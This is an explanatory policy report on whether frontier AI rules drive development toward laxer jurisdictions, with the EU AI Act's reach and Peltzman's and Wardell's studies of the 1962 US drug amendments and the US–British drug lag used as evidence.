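# Do legal and safety constraints push frontier AI development toward less careful jurisdictions?

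## What lag and leakage mean, and why drugs are the test case

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, and the companies that build them now face several kinds of constraint. Governments pass laws on testing, reporting and release. Copyright law limits what a company may copy to train a model. Companies also restrain themselves, for instance by withholding a model from the public while they check it for dangerous abilities. Opponents of strict rules often argue that the risky work will continue anyway and that the rules only change where it happens. The industry group ACT warned in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that "capital and talent will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions" if American policymakers followed the European Union's approach to digital markets.

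The argument is more serious when it concerns safety rather than lost investment, because it then implies that a strict rule can leave the world worse off than no rule. An early version appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which calls the problem regulatory flight and warns that rules for frontier models "could prove counterproductive" if they lead companies to move to places with less onerous ones. The paper proposes such rules, so the passage is a concession rather than lobbying against them.

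If a country requires expensive safety work before anyone trains a very large model, a developer may train the model in a country that requires none. The strict country can then no longer monitor the work and loses most of its power over it. It still bears the risk, because a model trained abroad can help someone build a weapon or break into a network at home. Before the rule, the developer was at least within reach of that country's courts and inspectors.

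Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold set out the choices that could lead there, treating AI regulation as a game that starts inside one country. The government decides whether to regulate. Companies comply or evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market. Other countries add another option, regulatory arbitrage, which means exploiting differences between countries' rules. In their example, the Trump administration rescinded several federal AI safety measures in January 2025 through Executive Order 14179, and they think companies may take this as an invitation to shift operations to the United States. In the full article, *AI regulation* (2025), they argue that governments must weigh the risk of arbitrage against that of fragmentation, where rules differ so much that companies need a separate product for each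 country. They describe the moves open to a company but don't estimate how often companies make them. Several of the cases they cite are withdrawals from a market, such as Google and Meta leaving China over its censorship laws, and a company can withdraw from a market without moving any work.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the wider case for deregulating to stay ahead. Abiri says this case rests on three premises: that a lead gained by dropping safeguards lasts, that safeguards slow developers down a great deal, and that racing ahead without them makes a country safer. Abiri disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A lead that short hardly justifies giving up much safety, but if capabilities spread that fast, a rule in one country also does little to keep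 them from developers in another. Abiri adds that investment flows toward regulated markets. ACT predicts the reverse, and only evidence about what companies have done can settle the disagreement.

### Four terms

A *lag* is the delay between a product's release in one country and its later release in another. If a company releases an AI assistant in the United States in March and in Germany in November, the German lag is eight months. A product that never reaches Germany has no measurable lag, so such products need a separate count.

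*Leakage* is activity that a rule removes from one place or company and that reappears under weaker rules or with a less careful actor. Suppose a country starts requiring licences for large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Developers cancel ten runs there and, because of the rule, carry out four of them in a country without licences. The leakage rate is the share of the removed activity that reappears elsewhere because of the rule, here 40 percent. A run that the developer would have moved anyway, for example to get cheaper electricity, does not count. Even though six runs never happen, the rule could increase the total danger if moving makes the other four dangerous enough.

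Leakage can happen by *relocation*, in which a company moves its own training, staff, computing power or headquarters. For example, a developer might shift its training from a data centre in France to one in Texas to escape a French rule. Leakage can also happen by *displacement*, in which nobody moves but a less constrained company gains what the constrained one gives up. A developer that spends four months testing a model may lose customers to a rival in the same city that released a similar model with hardly any tests. Anderljung and colleagues use "regulatory flight" to mean relocation. Displacement is harder to observe, and a company's own caution can cause it as easily as a law can.

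A lag does not by itself cause displacement. Lancieri and colleagues mention that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Europeans got those products late or not at all, which was a real disadvantage for them, but the delay did not shift any work to less careful developers. It would have led to displacement only if Europeans had turned to a less careful supplier in the meantime.

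The things that can move are also separate from one another:

| What moves | What an observer would see | What can stay where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A product on sale in one country, late or missing in another | All of the development work |
| Training runs | A model trained in a data centre abroad | The researchers, who can start the run remotely |
| Computing power | New chips and data centres in another country | Headquarters and most staff |
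| Researchers | Transfers, resignations, a new office abroad | The chips |
| Headquarters | A new legal seat | Possibly every engineer |
| Technical lead | A rival's model overtaking the constrained company's | Everything physical |

An executive who threatens to "leave" a jurisdiction could mean almost any of these rows, and their effects on safety would differ greatly. Moving the company's legal seat may change little about how anyone trains or tests a model, while losing a technical lead may change a great deal even if no person or machine moves abroad.

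### Rules that a company cannot escape by moving

A company gains nothing by moving if the rule depends on where its customers are. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, describes it as the EU's ability to set standards for global markets through the pull of its own market. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford 2021) gives five conditions for it: a large consumer market, a regulator with the capacity to use that market power, the political will to write strict rules, a target that cannot move away, and production that a company cannot profitably divide between strict and lax markets. The immobile target matters most for leakage, because capital can leave when rules become burdensome but consumers stay, and a company that wants to sell to them has to follow the rules where they live. Bradford contrasts the Brussels effect with a race to the bottom, in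 which countries compete by weakening their standards.

Whether the company also changes what it sells outside Europe depends on whether production is divisible. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to AI before the AI Act became law. They expected companies to sell the European version elsewhere when a second version would be expensive, as when developers would have to change a basic feature early on and then maintain two systems. They thought this less likely for products with regional markets, such as credit scoring. They tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's rules would spread, especially through large American technology companies.

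The EU AI Act follows the same design. Its *Article 2* covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the Union. An American developer that moves to Singapore still owes the same duties on every model it sells in Germany. *Recital 106* applies the Act's copyright duties to these models wherever they were trained. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some readers see the Act's scope rules as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding it by relocating.

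The design has gaps. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The Act also does not cover a developer that stays out of Europe altogether. Anderljung and colleagues argued that the stage before release matters because someone may steal a model from its developer, or the developer may use it internally without ever selling it. For that stage they considered licences to develop a frontier model, yet their remedy for regulatory flight was to tie rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use. Rules on sale are hard to escape by moving, but they apply too late to address the risks before release. Rules on training apply early enough, but developers can escape them more easily by training elsewhere. Rules on sale also do not prevent displacement outside the market they cover.

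Bertuzzi and Miller (2026) observe in *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'* that Europe is too large and profitable a market for companies to give up easily, while most of the leading AI companies are in California. A company can more easily avoid a rule by relocating if the rule depends on where its developers work than if it depends on where its customers live.

The strength of the Brussels effect for AI is disputed. Lancieri and colleagues consider it unlikely in the short to medium term. Allison and Rugova, in CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, describe American officials making tariff relief conditional on looser European digital rules. The EU has since amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* argues that the change weakens Europe as a global standard-setter. On the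 other side, the Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation sample of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mention the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. Mentioning the Act takes little effort, though, and *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only one provider, the European company Mistral, that explicitly referred to it in its privacy documents. Most of this dispute is about whether European standards spread beyond Europe. The case against relocation requires only that companies keep selling in Europe and obey its rules there.

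### What "less careful" could mean

The claim also assumes that the work ends up with someone less careful, which doesn't follow from its moving abroad. A country can be strict about one thing and lax about another. Lancieri and colleagues note that China tightly controls training data and foreign AI systems, but that is no evidence of how well Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities. The useful comparison is between laws on the same danger. Anderljung and colleagues list what a regime for frontier models would need, which can serve as a checklist: safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, protection for whistleblowers, and an authority able to punish violations. Enforcement has to be assessed separately, because a strict law may constrain developers very little if the regulator is passive.

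For companies, the same paper proposes practices that outsiders can partly verify. A careful developer tests for dangerous capabilities before release, lets external experts examine the model, bases the release decision on the results, and keeps monitoring the model afterwards. Public commitments are easier to find but less informative. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in full, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on security. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector, found that models from signatories averaged only slightly higher on transparency than the rest (27.6 against 26.3), and nearly all of the difference came from documents about permitted and intended use. A signature is therefore weak evidence of care, and a company's actions before releasing a particular model are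 better evidence when outsiders can find out about them.

### How drug approval works, and why it offers a test

In the United States a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. This is a pre-market rule, meaning a company must satisfy it before selling or releasing a product. Laboratory and animal work comes first and takes roughly three to six years, according to the FDA's *Drug Approval*. The company then applies to test the drug in people, and the FDA has 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold, according to its *Step 3*. Phase 1 trials give the drug to between 20 and 100 people over several months, mainly to learn what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000, lasts one to four years, and is meant to show whether the drug works. About 70 percent of drugs get past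 Phase 1, 33 percent of those get past Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those get past Phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The company next files an application containing all its data, including any from studies abroad. Reviewers take six to ten months over a complete application, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, and the agency then approves the drug or sends a letter explaining what is wrong. No drug is free of side effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Two pivotal trials were the standard from the 1960s, according to BioPharma Dive, though Congress made exceptions easier in 1997. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would normally be enough.

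Anderljung and colleagues liken a licence to release a frontier model to this procedure, whose effects on drugs economists can measure. Congress tightened the law in 1962, so researchers can compare the years before and after. They can count the products, usually as new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active compound nobody had marketed before. Other rich countries, often supplied by the same manufacturers, had different rules in the same years, and their experience gives some idea of what would have happened in the United States without the change. AI is much harder to study this way because companies revise their models constantly, and the laws are recent and still changing. Drugs also differ from AI models in a way that matters for safety. A drug sold only in Britain poses little danger to people in Ohio, but a model released in one country may be available to download in every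 other. Drug history can therefore show whether a strict pre-market rule delays products or sends work abroad, but it is much less useful for understanding harm that comes back across the border.

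## The 1962 American drug law and Peltzman's estimate of its cost

In 1961 doctors in West Germany noticed an epidemic of birth defects among babies whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy. The drug left some 10,000 children worldwide with severely deformed limbs or other defects, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985). American pharmacies never sold it. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 already required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, had held up the application because she considered the testing inadequate. The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the news broke and might eventually have approved it, according to an article from the Cato Institute (2024), although people often say the agency had rejected it.

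Thalidomide still reached some Americans through drug testing, because the 1938 Act exempted drugs under investigation and in practice nobody in government supervised the tests. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets went to 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 patients took them, at least 624 of whom were pregnant, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

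Since 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on a different problem: companies that developed minor variants of existing drugs, patented them, and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. He proposed making companies prove their claims to the government first. His proposal probably would not have become law without thalidomide. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, complains that thalidomide was a safety failure, while the new requirement concerned efficacy, meaning whether a drug works. The complaint is only partly fair, because the law also dealt with the casual experiments through which thalidomide had reached American women.

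### What the amendments added

The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the FDA to reject any drug without "substantial evidence" that it does what its label claims. The Act defines such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. Companies could no longer rely on testimonials from doctors, as they often had.

The Act also regulated the trials themselves. The FDA could now require animal test results before anyone gave a drug to people, and it could require records and signed commitments from the doctors involved. Those doctors had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged this impractical or against the patient's interests.

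Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. The 1962 law still required the agency to approve an application or offer a hearing within 180 days, unless both sides agreed to a longer period, but the company could no longer start selling if the agency missed the deadline. A slow regulator could therefore keep a drug off the market by not finishing its review. Accounts of the law often say that it removed the time limit, but Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), describe the change more exactly as an effective repeal of automatic approval.

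Seidman illustrates the burden with applications from one manufacturer, Parke-Davis. Its application for an epinephrine preparation in 1938 was 27 pages long, and its application for another drug in 1958 was 430. The company submitted 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Some of the growth may have had other causes, because these were different drugs and the law passed only in October 1962.

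### How many drugs went missing

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's cost, starting with a count of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Between the same periods, introductions of other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing compounds, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

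A fall after a law is not yet a fall because of it, so Peltzman built a model of what companies would have done anyway. He assumed that they want a certain stock of drug formulas on the market, and that the size of this stock depends on how much medicine they expect to sell. Each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. In symbols:

n(t) = a + b·X(t−2) + c·P(t−2) − k·N(t−1)

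Here n is the number of new chemical entities in year t, X is the logarithm of prescriptions sold, P is the logarithm of real spending on doctors, and N is the number of formulas already introduced. The two-year lag reflects how long it took to develop a drug before 1962. Peltzman fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962. He estimated k at 0.67, which means companies closed about two thirds of the gap in a year. The equation accounted for 80 percent of the variation in introductions.

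New drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which suggests that something else started the decline. Peltzman's model reproduced nearly all of that drop from the demand for medicine alone. Using figures for the years after 1962, it predicted a recovery to an average of 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was lower by an average of 25 a year, or about 200 drugs over the period.

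Peltzman attributed all of the difference to the amendments. As a check, he fitted a simpler equation to 1960–62 data from 42 separate parts of the drug market. It predicted that introductions after 1962 would be 106 percent of their level in those three years, but the actual figure was 43 percent. A brief comparison with British introductions also supported his conclusion.

These figures cover only drugs sold in the United States. A missing drug might have been sold only abroad, or its developer might have dropped it altogether. Peltzman's estimate of 25 drugs a year therefore measures the activity that the rule removed from the United States, which is the denominator of a leakage rate. It doesn't measure how much of that activity reappeared elsewhere.

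### What the missing drugs were worth

Losing 25 drugs a year would be a benefit if all of them were useless, so Peltzman needed a value for new drugs. He derived it from the market using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. A patient who was willing to pay $5 for a prescription and paid $3 has a surplus of $2.

Peltzman needed a demand curve to estimate the surplus, so he took 58 observations of therapeutic categories, such as a class of painkillers, and compared the price of the new drugs in each category with their share of prescriptions a year after launch. Regressing share on price suggested that buyers hardly reacted to price. Regressing price on share suggested a reaction ten times as strong. Peltzman thought the first estimate was closer to the truth but used the midpoint of the two, which made the surplus smaller and so weakened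 the support for his conclusion.

With a straight demand curve, the surplus is the area of a triangle. Its height is the gap between the actual price and the price at which nobody would buy, and its base is the quantity sold. Peltzman expressed prices relative to older drugs in the same category and scaled everything to the American prescription market of 1970, worth $5.2 billion.

| | Before the law | After the law |
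|---|---|---|
| Relative price at which sales would stop | 1.872 | 1.390 |
| Actual relative price | 1.199 | 1.094 |
| New drugs' share of prescriptions | 12.59% | 5.54% |
| Size of the categories with new drugs | about $1,222 million | about $1,201 million |
| Consumer surplus a year | $51.9 million | $9.9 million |

For the period before the law, the calculation is half of (1.872 − 1.199), times 0.1259, times $1,222 million, which matches Peltzman's figure apart from rounding. The law appeared to cost consumers $42 million a year on each year's new drugs. Because those drugs stay in use, consumers lose the same $42 million every following year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent loss of $42 million a year is worth $420 million today. Each further year under the law added another $420 million loss, equal to about 8 percent of annual drug sales.

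That answer is complete only if buyers had judged the earlier drugs correctly, and Kefauver argued that they had not. If advertising had led doctors to prescribe many useless drugs, they should have lost interest after seeing poor results, and sales or prices should have fallen. Sales or prices of drugs that had passed the FDA's new test should have held up better.

Peltzman compared each group of drugs one year and four years after launch. Drugs introduced before the law held 8.3 percent of their markets both times, though their price fell from 1.41 to 1.33 times that of established drugs. The share held by drugs introduced after the law fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percent, while their relative price rose slightly. Demand had fallen a little more for the older group, and Peltzman attributed the entire difference to disappointment with ineffective drugs. Even on that assumption, the money wasted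 came to only $0.4 million in the first year. After allowing for this waste and projecting the figures forward, he estimated that the surplus from one year's new drugs was worth $491 million before the law and $82 million after it. If drugs stay useful for just 15 years, the loss shrinks from about $400 million to about $330 million.

Peltzman added about $50 million a year to his estimate of the cost because fewer new drugs meant less price competition for old ones, although the regression behind this figure explained less than 4 percent of the variation in prices. He concluded that, overall, the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

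The estimate is less certain than the count of drugs. When Peltzman stopped weighting the categories by size, the gap in annual surplus shrank by about a third. The result also depends on a drop in demand that his preferred equation puts at 0.090, with a standard error of up to 0.052, so the drop is not far from what chance could produce. Peltzman asked readers to treat the results as orders of magnitude.

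### Hospitals, state lists and the American Medical Association

Ordinary doctors might have prescribed useless drugs for years without noticing, so Peltzman looked for buyers and evaluators who should have been better at recognizing such drugs.

Peltzman looked first at hospitals, because many of them bought from a standard list drawn up by a specialist committee. A year after launch, the new drugs of 1960–62 had 14.0 percent of sales in their categories outside hospitals but only 5.6 percent inside. By the fourth year their share inside hospitals had doubled to 11.8 percent, close to the 13.6 percent outside, so hospitals had been slow to adopt these drugs but had not rejected them. For drugs introduced after the law, the first-year shares were nearly equal, at 4.7 percent outside hospitals and 4.9 percent inside. The first-year figures alone fit the view of the law's supporters that experts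 had always avoided bad drugs and the FDA now kept them from everyone else, but the later rise in hospital use does not. Peltzman found the pattern hard to understand. It would make sense if the committees were waiting for evidence, though they would then have been doing by choice what the law later required of everyone.

State welfare programmes kept lists of drugs they would pay for. If the FDA's screening worked, drugs introduced after 1962 should have appeared on these lists more often than older ones. In Illinois, 31 percent of drugs introduced between 1946 and 1962 were on the list, against 27 percent of those introduced from 1964 to 1970. In California the figures were 43 and 29 percent. Older drugs had had more time to get onto a list, so these figures are weak evidence against the law, but they don't support it.

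The American Medical Association's published evaluations were more favorable to the amendments. Peltzman counted a drug as doubtful if the association thought it might not work, or if a cheaper one seemed to work as well or better. By this strict standard, 16 of 80 new chemical entities from 1960–62 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share fell by about half, a difference that chance alone would produce about 7 percent of the time.

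Peltzman then estimated how much consumers wasted on new drugs. He counted the full price of drugs that might not work, but only the extra cost of drugs for which a cheaper one would have done as well or better. By this measure, consumers wasted $17.3 million a year before the law and $3.4 million a year after it. In both periods the waste was about a third of the surplus from all new chemical entities. He therefore concluded that the FDA had not picked out the bad drugs, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. The reduction in waste was worth $139 million for each year's drugs if the waste would have lasted forever, or $56 million if it would have faded as doctors learned. Both figures are well below his estimate of the loss.

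One weakness of the expert calculation, which Peltzman mentions only in a footnote, is that it leaves out combination drugs because the waste on them would have been extremely hard to price. The association directed much of its criticism at these drugs, on the ground that often only one ingredient did anything for a given symptom. Combinations made up most of the other new drugs, whose number fell by about 200 a year. The estimate of the law's savings therefore omits the group that shrank most in absolute numbers and that the experts liked least.

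### The replies to Peltzman

The first public response to Peltzman's paper came before it was published, at five days of hearings that Senator Gaylord Nelson held in February and March 1973. Nelson's staff saw the hearings as a chance to refute the law's critics. Seidman's account of them is the fullest record of the dispute, and it reflects poorly on the law's defenders. FDA officials said that the decline had started before 1962, but they didn't address the model Peltzman had used to account for this. They also said that he was counting the wrong thing, since the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the criteria for an important drug were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a statistically significant change. Grabowski and colleagues agree with him on this point, because most academic lists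 of important drugs also show a decline.

The senators had a better argument about sales. Nelson named a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought it should hardly be used, and asked whether market demand determines a product's scientific value. Peltzman answered that it worked the other way round, and that a drug with real merit ought to find buyers. That does not fully answer the objection, because his calculation also needs bad drugs to sell badly within about four years.

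Drug sales may be a poor measure of how much drugs help patients. Doctors choose drugs for their patients without paying for them. Seidman points out that doctors seldom learn much from experience without a large controlled experiment, because many patients get better anyway. Gieringer agrees with Peltzman's conclusion but thinks the link between drug revenues and health is dubious, given how lucrative worthless patent medicines used to be.

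Peltzman did have some evidence that doctors were learning. The 16 doubtful drugs from before 1962 lost an average of 12.9 percent of their market share each year. At that rate, though, a doubtful drug would still have about two thirds of its original share in the fourth year. Doctors learned so slowly that steady sales over four years are a poor guide to whether a drug works.

Economists also objected to Peltzman's paper. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the same journal. Gieringer cites it among the critiques of Peltzman's methods and assumptions, along with the testimony of Leonard Schifrin and Samuel Baker at the Nelson hearings. An earlier dissertation by James Jondrow had found the opposite of Peltzman's result, that the benefits of the efficacy requirement exceeded the expense of the extra tests. Gieringer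 objects that Jondrow left out the cost of delay, a serious omission because delay is the main charge against the law.

The most important criticism of Peltzman's estimate of the number of missing drugs is that he attributed the entire shortfall to regulation. Grabowski and colleagues point out that his model includes only demand, so the gap between its forecast and the actual number of new drugs also includes the effect of anything else that made drugs harder to discover or more expensive to develop after 1962. They list four other possible explanations for the decline, including that companies had used up the easier discoveries and that thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers regardless of the law. Gieringer thinks a good case can be made that the slowdown was at least partly voluntary.

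Still, regulation probably accounts for a good part of the fall in new drugs. Gieringer mentions a study by Steven Wiggins that used only data from the 1970s and estimated that regulation reduced the number of new drugs by 60 percent. That is close to what Peltzman's figures imply, and it does not depend on comparing the years before and after thalidomide. In *Peltzman Revisited*, a sympathetic reassessment, Mulligan (2021) regards the sharp and lasting fall in new drugs as Peltzman's most memorable finding and considers the quality of the missing drugs the harder problem.

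The two objections weaken different parts of Peltzman's argument. If the law caused only half of the $300 million to $400 million that he counted as lost surplus, the loss would still exceed the highest saving he could derive from the medical association's ratings. His verdict on the law would therefore hold, but his count of missing drugs would be too high. If doctors could not tell good drugs from bad, the count would be unaffected, but the dollar figures would lose most of their meaning.

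### The harms avoided

Peltzman's 1973 paper leaves out safety, a large omission for a law that passed because of thalidomide. He addressed it in a longer study in 1974 which, according to Gieringer, put the benefit of fewer drug accidents at less than $50 million and the cost of delaying especially effective drugs at $200 million. Seidman describes this part as highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters or breakthroughs there would have been under the old law. On Seidman's reading, Peltzman thought it safest to say that the amendments had so far neither prevented much harm nor held back any extraordinary advance. But he thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in exchange for faster progress. FDA officials responded at the hearings that they could not put a price on a human life or a severe birth defect. They still maintained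 that the benefits of regulation far outweighed its costs, though they measured neither.

Gieringer tried to make the estimate in lives. He listed the drug accidents since 1950 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people. Three were far larger than the rest: thalidomide; a concentrated isoproterenol asthma inhaler, which killed about 3,500 people in Britain and other countries in the 1960s; and the diarrhoea drug clioquinol, which killed or disabled more than 6,000 in Japan. All three accidents happened mainly outside the United States, in countries with looser rules. If they had happened on the same scale in the United States, thalidomide could have harmed between 10,000 and 19,000 children, and the inhaler could have killed around 8,000 people.

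Few of these harms count in the 1962 law's favor. The FDA had already stopped thalidomide under the older law. Isoproterenol and clioquinol were already on the American market in some form. Nobody had asked the FDA to approve the dangerous isoproterenol inhaler, and trials would probably not have revealed the danger, since it came from excessive use. Even thalidomide might have passed the new tests, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show its effect on the unborn. The law did make such a drug easier to stop, because an application no longer succeeded by default while a single official was asking for more data. If that raised the chance of catching one drug like thalidomide in a decade by ten percentage points, it would have spared 1,000 to 1,900 children on average.

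Gieringer compares this with the harm done by delay. He estimated how far new drugs had reduced American death rates between 1950 and 1977, chiefly from high blood pressure and stroke, and assumed that a delay in approval postpones all such gains equally. On that assumption, a one-year delay leads to 37,000 to 76,000 additional deaths per decade. These figures are his own best guesses, informed by conversations with medical experts, and he was arguing for a system in which the FDA would warn patients about untested drugs without banning them. The assumption of equal delay is also doubtful. Doctors were slow to use blood pressure drugs for years after the FDA had approved them, and most of the drugs behind his figures were approved before 1962, when reviews were short. His figures therefore give an idea of how many deaths a long delay could cause, but they don't measure how many the amendments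 caused.

Henninger cites an estimate from Peltzman's 1974 study that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from riskier sedatives because nitrazepam, a safer one, reached the United States five years later than Britain. At the Nelson hearings, when the senator pressed Peltzman for valuable medicines that the British had and Americans lacked, he cited the heart drug practolol. But Gieringer's table of accidents lists about 1,000 claims of injury from practolol in Britain between 1969 and 1975, which is a reason not to count every absent drug as a loss.

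None of these totals includes what patients take while they wait. Gieringer, citing press reports and testimony, mentions Americans who went abroad for treatment or bought unapproved medicines from black- and grey-market suppliers. Mulligan found that during the Covid-19 pandemic, before the FDA had approved a vaccine, large numbers of people turned to remedies outside its jurisdiction, whose sellers did not have to show that they were safe or effective. In that case, people shifted to less careful suppliers inside the country with the strict rule.

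## American and British drug introductions compared

In the early 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, began comparing the new drugs that American and British doctors could prescribe. His *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) counts the drugs that reached Britain first, those that reached America first, and those that only one of the two countries had, from 1962 to 1971. Critics of the FDA could already name drugs that had reached Europe first, but they said little about those that had reached America first, and most ignored drugs that only one country had. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) gives the fuller tables.

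Wardell counted new chemical compounds but not vaccines or new salts of old drugs. He took nine areas of medicine, from heart disease to anaesthesia, and recorded the year each drug went on sale in each country. Most of the dates came from market research publications, and he checked them with about fifty companies. He left out drugs that either country had before 1959 and drugs that companies had since withdrawn. The final list had 180 drugs, of which 82 were on sale in both countries by the end of 1971.

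| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries that this one had first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead on those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs sold only here at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |
| Average time those had been on sale | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |

The other 14 drugs arrived in both countries in the same year.

Each lead is an average over only the drugs that the country had first. The British figure of 2.8 years leaves out the 25 drugs that America had first and the 14 that arrived in both countries together, so it doesn't mean that Americans waited 2.8 years for a typical new drug. The American delays for the 43 drugs that Britain had first total 120 years, and the British delays for the 25 that America had first total 59 years. Averaged over all 82 drugs, America lagged by a net nine months or so.

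The nine-month figure leaves out every drug that had not yet arrived by Wardell's closing date. The asthma drug metaproterenol went on sale in Britain in 1962 but did not reach the United States until 1973, after that date, so its eleven-year lag appears in none of the averages. Long delays are the most likely to be left out, so the count of missing drugs is at least as informative as the average lag.

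However, the 77 drugs sold only in Britain do not show leakage, because most companies would presumably have sold them there even without the American rules.

### What Americans were missing

The gap varied widely between areas of medicine. Britain had ten cardiovascular, eight gastrointestinal and seven respiratory drugs that the United States lacked, while the United States had none in those areas that Britain lacked. Six cancer drugs were available only in Britain and four only in the United States, and Wardell and Lasagna considered none of them outstandingly good or bad.

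They surveyed specialists at British teaching hospitals to find out whether the missing drugs mattered. Asthma specialists had replaced the older drugs for opening the airways with salbutamol. Specialists treating gastric ulcers chose carbenoxolone more often than any other effective treatment. American doctors were unlikely to ask for such drugs, since the average doctor surveyed at one American medical centre had heard of only 1.6 of the twelve on the list.

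British patients also suffered some harm from the earlier access. Benziodarone, a heart drug, was on sale for about two and a half years before its maker withdrew it after eleven reported cases of jaundice. Wardell and Lasagna judged such harm small compared with the damage older drugs were doing in both countries, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. They could not add up the benefits, however, because doctors reported bad reactions to monitoring systems but nobody recorded good outcomes in the same way. Wardell was also a committed critic of the FDA. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), he estimated that the best use of the heart drug practolol after heart attacks would save at least 10,000 American lives a year, even though it had by then injured many British patients.

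A drug's absence does not prove that the regulator kept it out. Roche, the maker of the sleeping pill nitrazepam, had never applied to sell it for that purpose in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna suspected that the cost of American approval and the FDA's reluctance to accept foreign trials had discouraged the company, but even after extensive enquiries they could not separate these from its commercial reasons. Henninger attributes more than 3,700 deaths to the lack of nitrazepam, but Wardell and Lasagna's book gives 3,700 as a low estimate of all accidental American deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills over five years. Judging by how widely New Zealand doctors had adopted nitrazepam, they thought a safer pill, vigorously promoted and officially endorsed, could have prevented a third of those deaths.

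### The later counts

In 1971 Britain gave its drug controls legal force, while the FDA was trying to make its own reviews quicker and more realistic. Wardell and Lasagna treated this as a test, much as doctors stop a suspect drug to see whether a symptom fades. If strict regulation was making the United States lag behind Britain in introducing drugs, the lag should have shrunk once the two systems became more alike.

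The gap had narrowed by mid-1974. The British lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared, and Americans had gained several of the most important medicines they had lacked, although Britain remained ahead in blood pressure drugs. *The drug lag revisited* (Wardell, 1978) extended the count to 1976. Of 82 drugs that were new between 1972 and 1976, only 29 percent reached both countries in that time, and 2.4 times as many of these came to Britain first as to the United States. Of the drugs that reached only one country, Britain had 2.6 times as many. The share reaching both countries was low partly because the shorter period gave companies less time for a second launch.

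Wardell thought that more realistic regulation had helped to close the gap, but he also credited better American trials, more caution in Britain, publicity from his own earlier studies, and foreign companies becoming more efficient at entering the American market. He could not say how much each had contributed, so the test supports regulation as a cause but does not show how large its effect was.

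The gap then stopped closing. *The drug lag* (Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues, 1989) compared drug introductions in the two countries from 1977 to 1987. Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. For drugs available in both countries, the average lead was 60.7 months when Britain was first and 28.9 months when the United States was. Seventy drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

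The 60.7 months is again an average over only the drugs that Britain had first. Kaitin and colleagues put the lag at 1.9 years for both 1978–82 and 1983–87. The British lead was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and shortest for drugs against infections, at 0.8 years. Compared with Wardell's first decade, the numbers of drugs missing from each country had become much more equal, but Britain's average lead had grown from less than three years to five. Some of that growth may be good news for Americans, because a drug that had been missing from the United States for ten years adds a ten-year lead to the average when it arrives.

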